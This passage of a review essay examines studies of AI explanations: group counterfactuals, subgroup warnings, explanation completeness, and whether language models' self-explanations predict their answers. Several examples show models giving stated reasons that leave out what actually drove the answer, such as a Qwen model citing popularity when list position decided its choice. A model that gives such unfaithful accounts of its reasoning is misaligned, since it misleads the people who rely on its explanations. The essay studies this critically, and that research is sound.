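Warren and colleagues tested the method with 207 participants and a model of the Adult income data. In the training phase, participants predicted the model's output for 40 people in eight groups of five. After each prediction, they saw the right answer with an explanation. Some participants received separate counterfactuals, some received group counterfactuals, and some received group counterfactuals with a hint that the person was "part of a group of people with similar characteristics". Participants then predicted the model's output for 40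 new people, one at a time, without explanations or feedback.

| Explanations during training | Participants | Accuracy on new cases | Improvement since training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counterfactuals | 68 | 81.6% | 1.9 |
| Group counterfactuals | 70 | 83.9% | 4.9 |
| Group counterfactuals with hint | 69 | 83.2% | 3.4 |

The advantage of group counterfactuals over separate ones was 2.3 points, or slightly less than one extra correct answer out of 40. The means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 5.5 points. Warren and colleagues found no significant main effect of explanation type (p = 0.84) and no significant difference in improvement between the three conditions (p = 0.20).

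Page's test did show a significant trend (p = 0.013). It ranks the three conditions by accuracy on each test case and measures how well the ranks match a predicted order, which here was separate, group, then group with hint. The test statistic was 500, compared with an average of 480 expected by chance and 560 if all 40 cases had followed the predicted order.

This is weak evidence that group counterfactuals help and no evidence that the hint does. A statistic of 500 could arise if both group conditions did equally well and only the separate counterfactuals ranked lower. Average accuracy was also slightly lower with the hint than without it. The test treats the 40 cases as the sample, so it doesn't show that the result would hold with other cases.

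Warren and colleagues suggest that participants had little room to improve because they started at about 80% accuracy. The team had chosen the Adult data so that ordinary people would have some relevant knowledge, as farmers do about cows. The model was also right about every case in the study, so participants could often answer correctly by guessing a person's true income. But about a fifth of the answers were still wrong, which left room for a strong effect to appear.

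Everyone saw explanations and correct answers during training. Average accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.9%, but no condition received only the correct answers, so we cannot tell whether any of the explanations contributed to the increase.

For subgroups, the choice of test cases matters most. Warren and colleagues drew the 40 test cases at random from the dataset rather than from the eight groups that participants had studied. A participant could have learned all eight patterns and still gained little if few of the test cases fitted them. The hint would not have helped participants recognise which cases belonged to a group either, since it did not describe the characteristics the group shared.

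During training, people tended to be more accurate on groups whose members appeared close together. The correlation between a group's spacing and people's accuracy on it was strongest with the hint, at −0.69, but with only eight groups it would have to reach about 0.74 in size to be significant. The tendency could arise because a repeated target is easier to notice in consecutive explanations. But it also appeared with separate counterfactuals, so it may have little to do with the shared targets. Showing similar cases in sequence would be easy to test.

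### Telling users where an AI fails

People may benefit from information about a subgroup even if it doesn't explain the model's decisions. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how accurate an AI was on subgroups where it performed badly. They call such statements behaviour descriptions. The 225 participants had to find the right answer for each case rather than predict the AI's answer, so the study measured how well they used the AI.

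Participants worked on one of three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. They did so without help, with an AI, or with an AI and behaviour descriptions. The AI was a simulation with a fixed number of errors:

| Cases (30 per person) | Correct AI answers | Example from the reviews task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from the whole dataset | 19 (95%) | Any review |
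| 5 from a weak subgroup | 2 (40%) | Reviews under 50 words |
| 5 from a weaker subgroup | 1 (20%) | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |

The AI was right in 73% of cases overall, although participants were told that it was 90% accurate. The group given descriptions saw a statement next to every case from a subgroup where the AI performed poorly, for example that it was 20% accurate for this type of case.

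People who had both the AI and the descriptions were about 14 points more accurate than people without help on the reviews, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. Accuracy did not differ significantly on the satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. These gains combine the effects of the AI and the descriptions. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the descriptions than with the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

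In one of the six weak subgroups, two similar woodpecker species, people with the AI alone did significantly worse than people without help. The descriptions removed this harm. In the other five, the three conditions did not differ significantly. On ordinary cases, where the AI was usually right, both groups with the AI did better than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other. This result does not support Cabrera and colleagues' suggestion that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI in these cases, though the suggestion is plausible, since people may trust an AI more when they know where it fails.

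The reviews task shows how hard it can be to act on a correct statement about a subgroup. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer for ordinary reviews and reversed it for both weak subgroups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. People with descriptions did worse than the AI alone, which got 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

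People didn't have to recognise which cases belonged to a subgroup, because the software showed the statement on each relevant case. This set r to 1 in the earlier formula, so any remaining errors came from how people used the information. The study therefore doesn't show whether people could have noticed for themselves that a review was short or had too many exclamation marks, and remembered what this meant for the AI's accuracy.

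People who were given descriptions improved by about 0.6 points per case on the reviews and 0.3 on the birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points over 30 cases. They may have been learning about the subgroups, or just getting better at combining the descriptions with the AI's answers. A final round without the descriptions would have distinguished the two.

### Finding the subgroup in the first place

A developer has to know that a model does poorly on a subgroup before they can warn anyone about it. Some algorithms search for such subgroups by clustering cases on which the model makes many errors. A person then describes what the cases in each cluster have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these descriptions correctly identify where the model does poorly.

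Johnson and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in photographs and ran two such algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on five types of object, including trains and broccoli. Each algorithm produced 20 groups of images, and the researchers added 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, with up to 20 images per group, and described where the model performed badly. They had to infer the subgroup from examples, whereas people usually apply a rule to a subgroup someone else has named.

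To check a description, the researchers collected other images that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. If D is the set of images with a given object and Φ the images that match the description, then:

gap = accuracy on D − accuracy on Φ

They counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the others matched too few images.

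| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. This is encouraging for Domino, but more than a quarter of the descriptions it prompted were still wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong description might collect new training data for a subgroup that had no problem.

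People had little chance of noticing such mistakes from the images alone, because the number of images that matched a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two algorithms.

The reason is probably that the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model detects 70% of trains, in snow or otherwise, and the dataset contains 200 photographs of trains in snow, so the model misses 60 of them. An algorithm could easily produce a cluster of 20 snowy photographs that includes 15 of the misses. Anyone who saw the cluster would conclude that snow was the problem, but it is not a representative sample of the snowy photographs, and the model does as well in snow as elsewhere.

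Johnson and colleagues also showed each group of images to three people. For one group, all three wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. But all three people gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups that the algorithms had found, and for 30% they gave three different ones. People shown the same images therefore often infer different subgroups.

One remedy they propose is to show users examples that contradict their description. Cheng and colleagues built something similar into their tool for tabular data. In an invented scenario, a medical student suspects that a model predicts no diabetes risk for anyone under 40 with low blood sugar. The tool searches for small changes to a patient's data that would reverse the prediction while staying within these limits. It finds some, so the student adds limits on body mass index and other features until the search finds no more.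 The final subgroup contains 86 of the 768 patients.

This procedure is a sensible way to find where a rule stops holding, although finding no exceptions does not prove there are none. Cheng and colleagues offered three such scenarios and interviews with three medical students as evidence for the tool, but did not measure whether users reached correct conclusions.

### Separating the rule from its members

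Researchers could measure both skills with a modest change to the study by Warren and colleagues. They would draw some test cases from the subgroups that people had studied, then ask whether comparable members belong to the subgroup, what the model predicts for them when a label names the subgroup, and what it predicts without a label. Answers to the first question give r, the share of members that people recognise. Answers to the second give a, people's accuracy once they know that a case belongs.

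Suppose people recognise 60% of self-employed applicants from their job titles, and predict correctly for 90% when applicants are labelled as self-employed. If they are right half the time about those they don't recognise, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 74% without labels. If the measured accuracy is near 74%, better labels could raise it to about 90%. An accuracy of 60% would suggest that people recognise self-employed applicants when asked but don't think of the rule when they need it, so a reminder might help more than a longer explanation.

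The test would also need cases from outside the subgroup. Someone who applied the savings requirement to everybody would make no mistakes about the self-employed, but would wrongly predict rejection for every employee who had enough income but savings below 10.

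## Do people understand a model better when the explanation is more complete?

More complete explanations seem to help people describe how a model works. They have also helped people predict its outputs, but only when the full description was short enough to use. Much of the case for completeness comes from the small study of a music recommender mentioned earlier.

### Seventeen listeners and a music recommender

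Kulesza and colleagues recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists. The recommender chose 20 more based on similar listeners, and its 100 decision trees then picked songs by those artists. Participants heard up to eight songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

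The explanation of the song choice varied in soundness. Completeness depended on how much of the rest of the system the sheets covered:

| Group | People | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
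| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | A tree with one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

To score people's understanding, the researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Correct statements included naming a song feature that the system used, or saying that the artists came from similar listeners. Incorrect ones included naming a feature the system didn't have, or saying that it followed a single path through one decision tree.

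The group with the most sound and complete explanations had three of the top four scores. The highest score was 8.4. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average, and the two groups with less complete explanations did worst. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the group with medium soundness and completeness to do best, because they thought the fullest explanations would overwhelm people.

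With four or five people per group, this could be luck. If the explanations made no difference, one of the four groups would still take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The chance is only 2% for the group that actually did so, but the researchers had not predicted that it would win.

The study's scoring and design also make it hard to credit completeness alone for better scores. The medium group's explanation showed a single decision tree, so participants could lose marks for repeating what it showed, while the flow chart contained one of the correct answers. No group received an explanation low in both soundness and completeness, which would have helped separate the two effects. Participants described the whole system but never had to predict whether it would recommend another song or how it would treat a particular type of song.

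A qualitative study of this size is better at revealing how people misunderstand a model. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing every feature it used. Only two people mentioned the system's confidence, once each. The flow chart seemed more useful, since half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

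Kulesza and colleagues also suggest that very sound explanations of the song choice drew attention away from the other parts of the explanation. People given these very sound explanations looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But only half of the people in the high-soundness group had received a flow chart. If the average includes the other half, those who had one looked at it 1.6 times on average, and there is no longer evidence of distraction.

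### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar but larger experiment with 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course. They watched a program that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. One group saw maps of the parts of the game the program focused on, one saw bars showing the rewards it predicted for each move, one saw both, and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants guessed the program's next move, then saw the move and their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the program made decisions.

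Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent as a whole significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The fuller explanation did not clearly help people predict single moves. Their success at prediction varied markedly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session.

The descriptions also suggest that different explanations convey different facts. Eight participants noticed that the program predicted penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, which is a fact about a subgroup of situations. Ten of those fifteen had seen the attention maps, but about half of all participants had, so this could easily be chance.

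### The cost of longer rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants used sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. With the rules still on screen, participants worked out a recommendation, checked one, or said whether a change to the case would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right.

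Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, 900 in all, but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions. The table shows how many more seconds people took to answer with each addition, counting only correct answers.

| Addition to the rules | Range tested | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
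| One more item in each rule's output | 2 or 5 items | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2 to 5 appearances | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

New concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, added the most time. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, compared with about 9 for going from two lines to ten. Repetition had no significant effect. Based on the reported p-values, the effects of length were significant only for medicines after correction for multiple tests, although the paper's text has meals instead.

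People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when the rules wrote out its conditions each time. An explanation might therefore be slower to use if it defines a subgroup separately from its rule than if it includes the subgroup's condition in the rule.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this led people to slow down rather than make more errors. In their pilot studies, time pressure made people much less accurate. The results also describe only people who had already shown that they could use such rules, because the others were excluded.

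This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of completeness, because every set of rules fully described the imaginary system. A ten-line set described a more complicated alien than a two-line set did, not more of the same alien. Each question was also about a new alien so that people would not generalise from one question to the next.

### Seeing the formula and noticing mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) distinguished the ability to predict a model's output from the ability to notice when the output is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that added up weighted features.

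The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others a model with eight. Within each group, some could see the formula and others could not. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same flats, with all eight features listed, and for the ten ordinary test flats both models gave the same rounded prices. After ten practice flats, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The 2021 version of the paper gives their average error in guessing the model's prediction:

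| Model | Formula hidden | Formula visible |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $206,000 | $132,000 |
| Eight features | $239,000 | $261,000 |

Showing the formula makes an explanation more complete because it reveals exactly how the model works. For the two-feature model, showing it cut people's error in predicting the model's output by about a third. For the eight-feature model, their error was slightly higher with the formula than without it, even though they could have used the formula to calculate the output exactly.

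The design also comes close to testing an incomplete explanation. The eight-feature model gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights as the two-feature model, so someone who knew only those two weights could have predicted the larger model's rounded prices for the ordinary flats. People who saw the short formula had half the error of those who saw the long one. Leaving six features out of the explanation might therefore have helped people predict the larger model, though no group saw a shortened version of its formula.

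People with the short formula were best at predicting the model's prices for ordinary flats, but seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model on an unusual one. One test flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models overpriced it because they added $350,000 per bathroom without accounting for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

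Two further experiments tested why seeing the formula did harm. In the first, 1,000 people estimated every price before hearing about the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. The second used 800 people and only the two-feature model. The harm returned, but disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. The short formula contains few numbers, so "distraction" may be a better word. Either way, the remedy was to draw attention to the subgroup. People could have worked out from the formula how the model would price flats with too many bathrooms, but they didn't connect the formula with the flat in front of them.

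### Does the extra information reach the reader?

People can only benefit from a more complete explanation if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would drop out. Participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. One group received no explanation, while the others saw which features had mattered through a bar chart, a text or highlighting in the data table.

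In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step, though the figure may include people who had no explanation to read. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, asking readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. The 87% figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone tested had already made the same choice as the AI, and people spent only about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them. The researchers also concede that they hid the instruction too well.

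This matters for generalising because an explanation of an unsurprising prediction may still contain a condition that is relevant to other cases. For example, an employee who expects to get a loan has little reason to read a sentence about the self-employed.

Spending longer on an explanation did not make people good at telling when the AI was right. The text and the highlighting were meant to convey the same information, but people spent about twice as long on the text and were more likely to switch to the AI's answer after reading it. Among people with no experience of AI, those given the text switched in 77% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 73% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

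Other studies give similar hints. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added written explanations to charts, and the median time 128 people spent on a page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. It rose much more in an earlier sample of 63. The timer also ran while people entered ratings, so it measures reading time only roughly. *Better Together?* (2024) arranged explanations in layers of increasing detail, but several participants answered from intuition instead of searching the layers. Some said the information most important to them was in the deepest layer.

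### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they varied different things and scored different tasks:

| Experiment | What varied | What people did | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Parts of the system described, and soundness | Described the whole system | Probably better descriptions |
| Anderson and colleagues | Kinds of explanation | Described the whole agent and predicted single moves | Better descriptions, no clear gain in prediction |
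| Lage and colleagues | Length and structure of a full set of rules | Applied visible rules to one case | Slower answers, similar accuracy |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Number of features, and whether the formula was visible | Predicted single outputs and estimated prices | Better prediction with a short formula, worse correction of a large mistake |

Each part of a model that people learn about can improve their description of the whole system. But to predict a single output, they have to pick out the relevant part and apply it, and extra detail can make this harder. To notice a mistake, they need knowledge from outside the model, which a more complete explanation of the model doesn't provide.

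The loan example shows how these effects could combine. Suppose readers have to predict decisions about the 600 applicants with an income of at least 40. A short explanation mentions only income, and its readers all predict approval. A fuller one adds the savings requirement for the self-employed, but a share h of readers find it confusing and guess at random, while the rest apply it perfectly.

| Explanation | Employees (480) | Self-employed (120) | All (600) |
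|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Fuller, h = 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fuller, h = 30% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The fuller explanation is better on average if fewer than one in five readers give up. For the self-employed, it is better unless every reader gives up. Researchers who reported only the overall average could therefore conclude that the fuller explanation is worse, even when it greatly helps the subgroup that the short one left out.

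### A test of completeness alone

None of these experiments varied how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covered while keeping everything else the same. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, found that most studies did not deliberately vary qualities such as completeness.

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) comes close to testing this. It first explains how a model prices typical houses, for example at $17,000 per bathroom, then adds a correction for an atypical subgroup, such as $51,000 more per bathroom in larger houses. Bo and colleagues compared this two-step explanation with a single set of weights for all houses. The version with the correction is longer and also imitates the model more closely, so a difference in understanding could come from length, fidelity or the mention of a second subgroup.

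A cleaner test would hold length and soundness fixed and vary only which subgroups the explanation describes. For the loan model, every participant could read that the model approves employees with an income of at least 40. The second sentence would then differ:

- **Both subgroups described:** "It approves self-employed people with an income of at least 40 and savings of at least 10."
- **Employees only:** "It rejects employees with an income below 40, even if they have savings of at least 10."

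Both sentences are true, have 17 words and mention the same two numbers. Participants would then predict decisions for new applicants from each subgroup. For a subgroup g, the effect of describing it is:

effect(g) = P(correct on g | g described) − P(correct on g | equally long explanation without g)

A third version could describe only the self-employed, so that researchers could calculate the effect for employees too. They would have to report results for each subgroup separately, because words used to describe one can't be used to describe the other.

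Half the participants could keep the explanation in view while they answered. If describing the self-employed helped only this half, the others had probably forgotten the rule. If it helped neither half, a question about the second sentence would show whether people had read it.

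## Do language models' explanations of themselves help predict their answers to related questions?

A language model's explanation of its own answer often helps another language model predict its answers to related questions. But when 28 people tried to make such predictions, explanations raised their accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. A self-explanation is more text generated by the model, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

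Researchers evaluate these explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which takes four steps to measure:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It can write its reasons before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it (a post-hoc explanation).
2. Someone, usually another language model, writes or selects related questions.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, predicts the answers to the related questions, first without the explanation and then with it.
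4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the predictions.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* When GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it said yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

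They proposed two measures. Let C* be the set of related questions that the explanation settles, h(x′) the answer a reader would infer for question x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Then:

precision = share of questions x′ in C* for which h(x′) = o(x′)

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

Similarity can be measured, for example, by dividing the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a more varied set of questions.

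Suppose a language model decides on loans by the rules of the earlier loan example. It approves an employee with an income of 50 and savings of 5 "because your income is at least 40". Someone then asks the model about four similar applicants: employees with incomes of 45, 60 and 30, and a self-employed person with an income of 50. From the explanation, a reader would expect the model to reject only the applicant with an income of 30. The model also rejects the self-employed person, so three of the reader's four predictions are right and the precision is 75%. Without the question about the self-employed person, it would have been 100%, so the score depends heavily on who writes the questions.

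Generality is related to coverage, but it measures how varied the inputs are, not how many there are. An explanation that settles only two questions has a generality of 1 if those questions share no words, while one that settles every loan application would score low because applications are worded so similarly. The share of related questions that an explanation settles is closer to coverage. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this share was between 53% and 59% for the general-knowledge questions, but GPT models had written those questions to suit the explanations, so the share of all possible questions would be far lower.

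The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Chains of thought were not substantially more precise than post-hoc explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does depend on what an explanation claims. But the researchers did not include a condition without explanations, so the gain from explanations is unknown.

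Precision was unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation, so people's approval can't replace this test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem when models explain a decision by editing the input until they would decide differently. Larger models were better at finding edits that changed their decisions. Prompting a model to base its edits on reasons brought the edits closer to what people consider important, but made them less likely to change the decision. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to tasks in which the model writes longer texts.

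### What people infer from an answer alone

People also draw conclusions from a model's answers when they have no explanation. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way they do this the human generalisation function. They write b(x | f) for a person's estimate of the probability that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) for the estimate after seeing the model's answer to another question x′. The change in belief is:

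Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

They collected 18,972 such estimates online, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs. BERT predicted these changes better than larger models did, so people's generalisations follow regular patterns.

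Language models fit these patterns only partly. Larger models matched people's expectations better when the consequences of mistakes were minor, but worse when they were serious, because a short interaction left people too confident in the most capable models. When the consequences were serious, GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker model on the questions people chose to give it.

Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how subgroups cause this. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a few problems may trust it with all mathematics. If the user gives it the three types of problem equally often, it will be right two thirds of the time. The weaker model will always be right, because the user gives it only arithmetic.

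Participants estimated whether the model would be right, but did not have to predict its answer. For a yes/no question, the two tasks are equivalent for anyone who knows the correct answer.

### People and model judges on the same questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* measured how much explanations help people and model judges predict a model's answers. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Three language models each wrote one set of follow-up questions, and four more sets came from specific kinds of edit.

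| Follow-up question | Example of the change | People's accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model (average of three) | – | 53% | 53% |
| Assumption reversed | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
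| Quantity changed | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions in each of the seven sets, this is roughly 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw the explanations second, so practice may have contributed. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

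Participants' comments suggest that people did well when the follow-up question mentioned a reason the explanation had given, and struggled when it changed a condition the explanation didn't address. A self-employed applicant who has read the employee's explanation would face this second problem. Some explanations led people away from a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

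Explanations helped model judges far more than people, raising average accuracy by 30 to 32 points for a weaker judge and 15 to 16 points for a stronger one. Much of this difference may come from the scoring. People had to guess every time, but the model judges could decline to answer, and declining seems to have counted as a mistake. This would explain why, without explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of questions with added context, where people scored 76%. An explanation could then raise a judge's score just by making it more likely to answer.

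The type of question also affected how much explanations helped model judges, though the pattern differed from that for people. The weaker judge usually gained most on questions that replaced a key term, while questions that changed a quantity were among those where the stronger judge gained most. Explanations also made both judges less likely to repeat the model's first answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

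### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide the strongest evidence that self-explanations contain useful information. They turned cases from seven tabular datasets into short descriptions and asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to classify them. One task was to predict from a patient's details whether they had heart disease. Each related question was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the original models' answers to the related questions, with and without seeing their explanations, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

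Explanations raised the judges' average accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, depending on the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues also normalised the gain by dividing it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. A value of 100% means that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they made predictions less accurate. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. This measure makes gains from a high starting point look large. A rise from 90% to 95% counts as 50%, while a rise from 60% to 65% counts as 12.5%. A model that answers the same question differently on different occasions also cannot reach 100%. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, the researchers estimated a maximum of 77.8%.

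The averages include some serious failures. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five judges to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle fits the first answer but leaves out the gender of the people at risk, much as the employee's explanation leaves out employment type.

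Mayne and colleagues then tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models' explanations lack. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the normalised gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Self-explanations therefore do seem to contain something specific to the model. But about nine tenths of the gain remained, so most of the useful information concerned the way capable models tend to approach such cases.

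### Verbalised attributions and self-written reasons

The form of an explanation can matter more than its source. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions, put into words, with reasons that models wrote themselves. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or indicated that the passage contained no answer. The judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

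| Explanation | Llama (points) | Mistral (points) | Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Attributions to whole sentences were more useful than the models' own post-hoc explanations, while attributions to single words were useless. Rewriting an attribution in fluent prose removed most of its value. Chains of thought were the most useful, although they had no advantage on StrategyQA. They may have helped partly because the models often wrote in them that the passage lacked the information needed, which helped the judge predict that the model would decline to answer.

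The follow-up was a random question about the same passage, so it may have had little to do with the original reasoning. Some of the gain probably came from explanations helping the judge understand the passage. Consistent with this, Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers.

A combination of explanations needs to be tested as a whole, because combining useful parts doesn't always make an explanation more useful. In Hong and Roth's experiment, adding influential words to the influential sentence made the explanation less useful than the sentence alone. Adding more sentences did help, raising the average gain from 13.8 points with one sentence to 16.9 with three. Combining different types of explanation may still help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied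 Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues that highlighted passages, written reasons and chains of thought offer complementary views of a model, and that no single form is enough for every task.

### When a model behaves unexpectedly

Self-explanations have been less useful for surprising behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches a model's responses to real users for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

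Five models, serving as judges, then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. None benefited from the self-explanations of two Qwen models. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on the causes their system had found. The new explanations helped the weakest judges but misled the strongest, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ, which seems likely. A sensible account of how to diagnose heart disease will often match what a model does, whoever writes it, but it is much less likely to reveal an odd cause of the model's answer. When a Qwen model had to pick two television shows from a list, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, and gave the show's popularity as a reason. When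 the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Can model judges bypass the explanation?

Most of these results depend on language models as judges. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues objected that such judges may solve the original task themselves and make little use of the explanation. They asked judges with up to 15 billion parameters to predict the outputs of text classifiers using concepts, feature attributions or written reasons.

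They had several pieces of evidence:

- Half the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 50%. Judges that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors without knowing anything about it.
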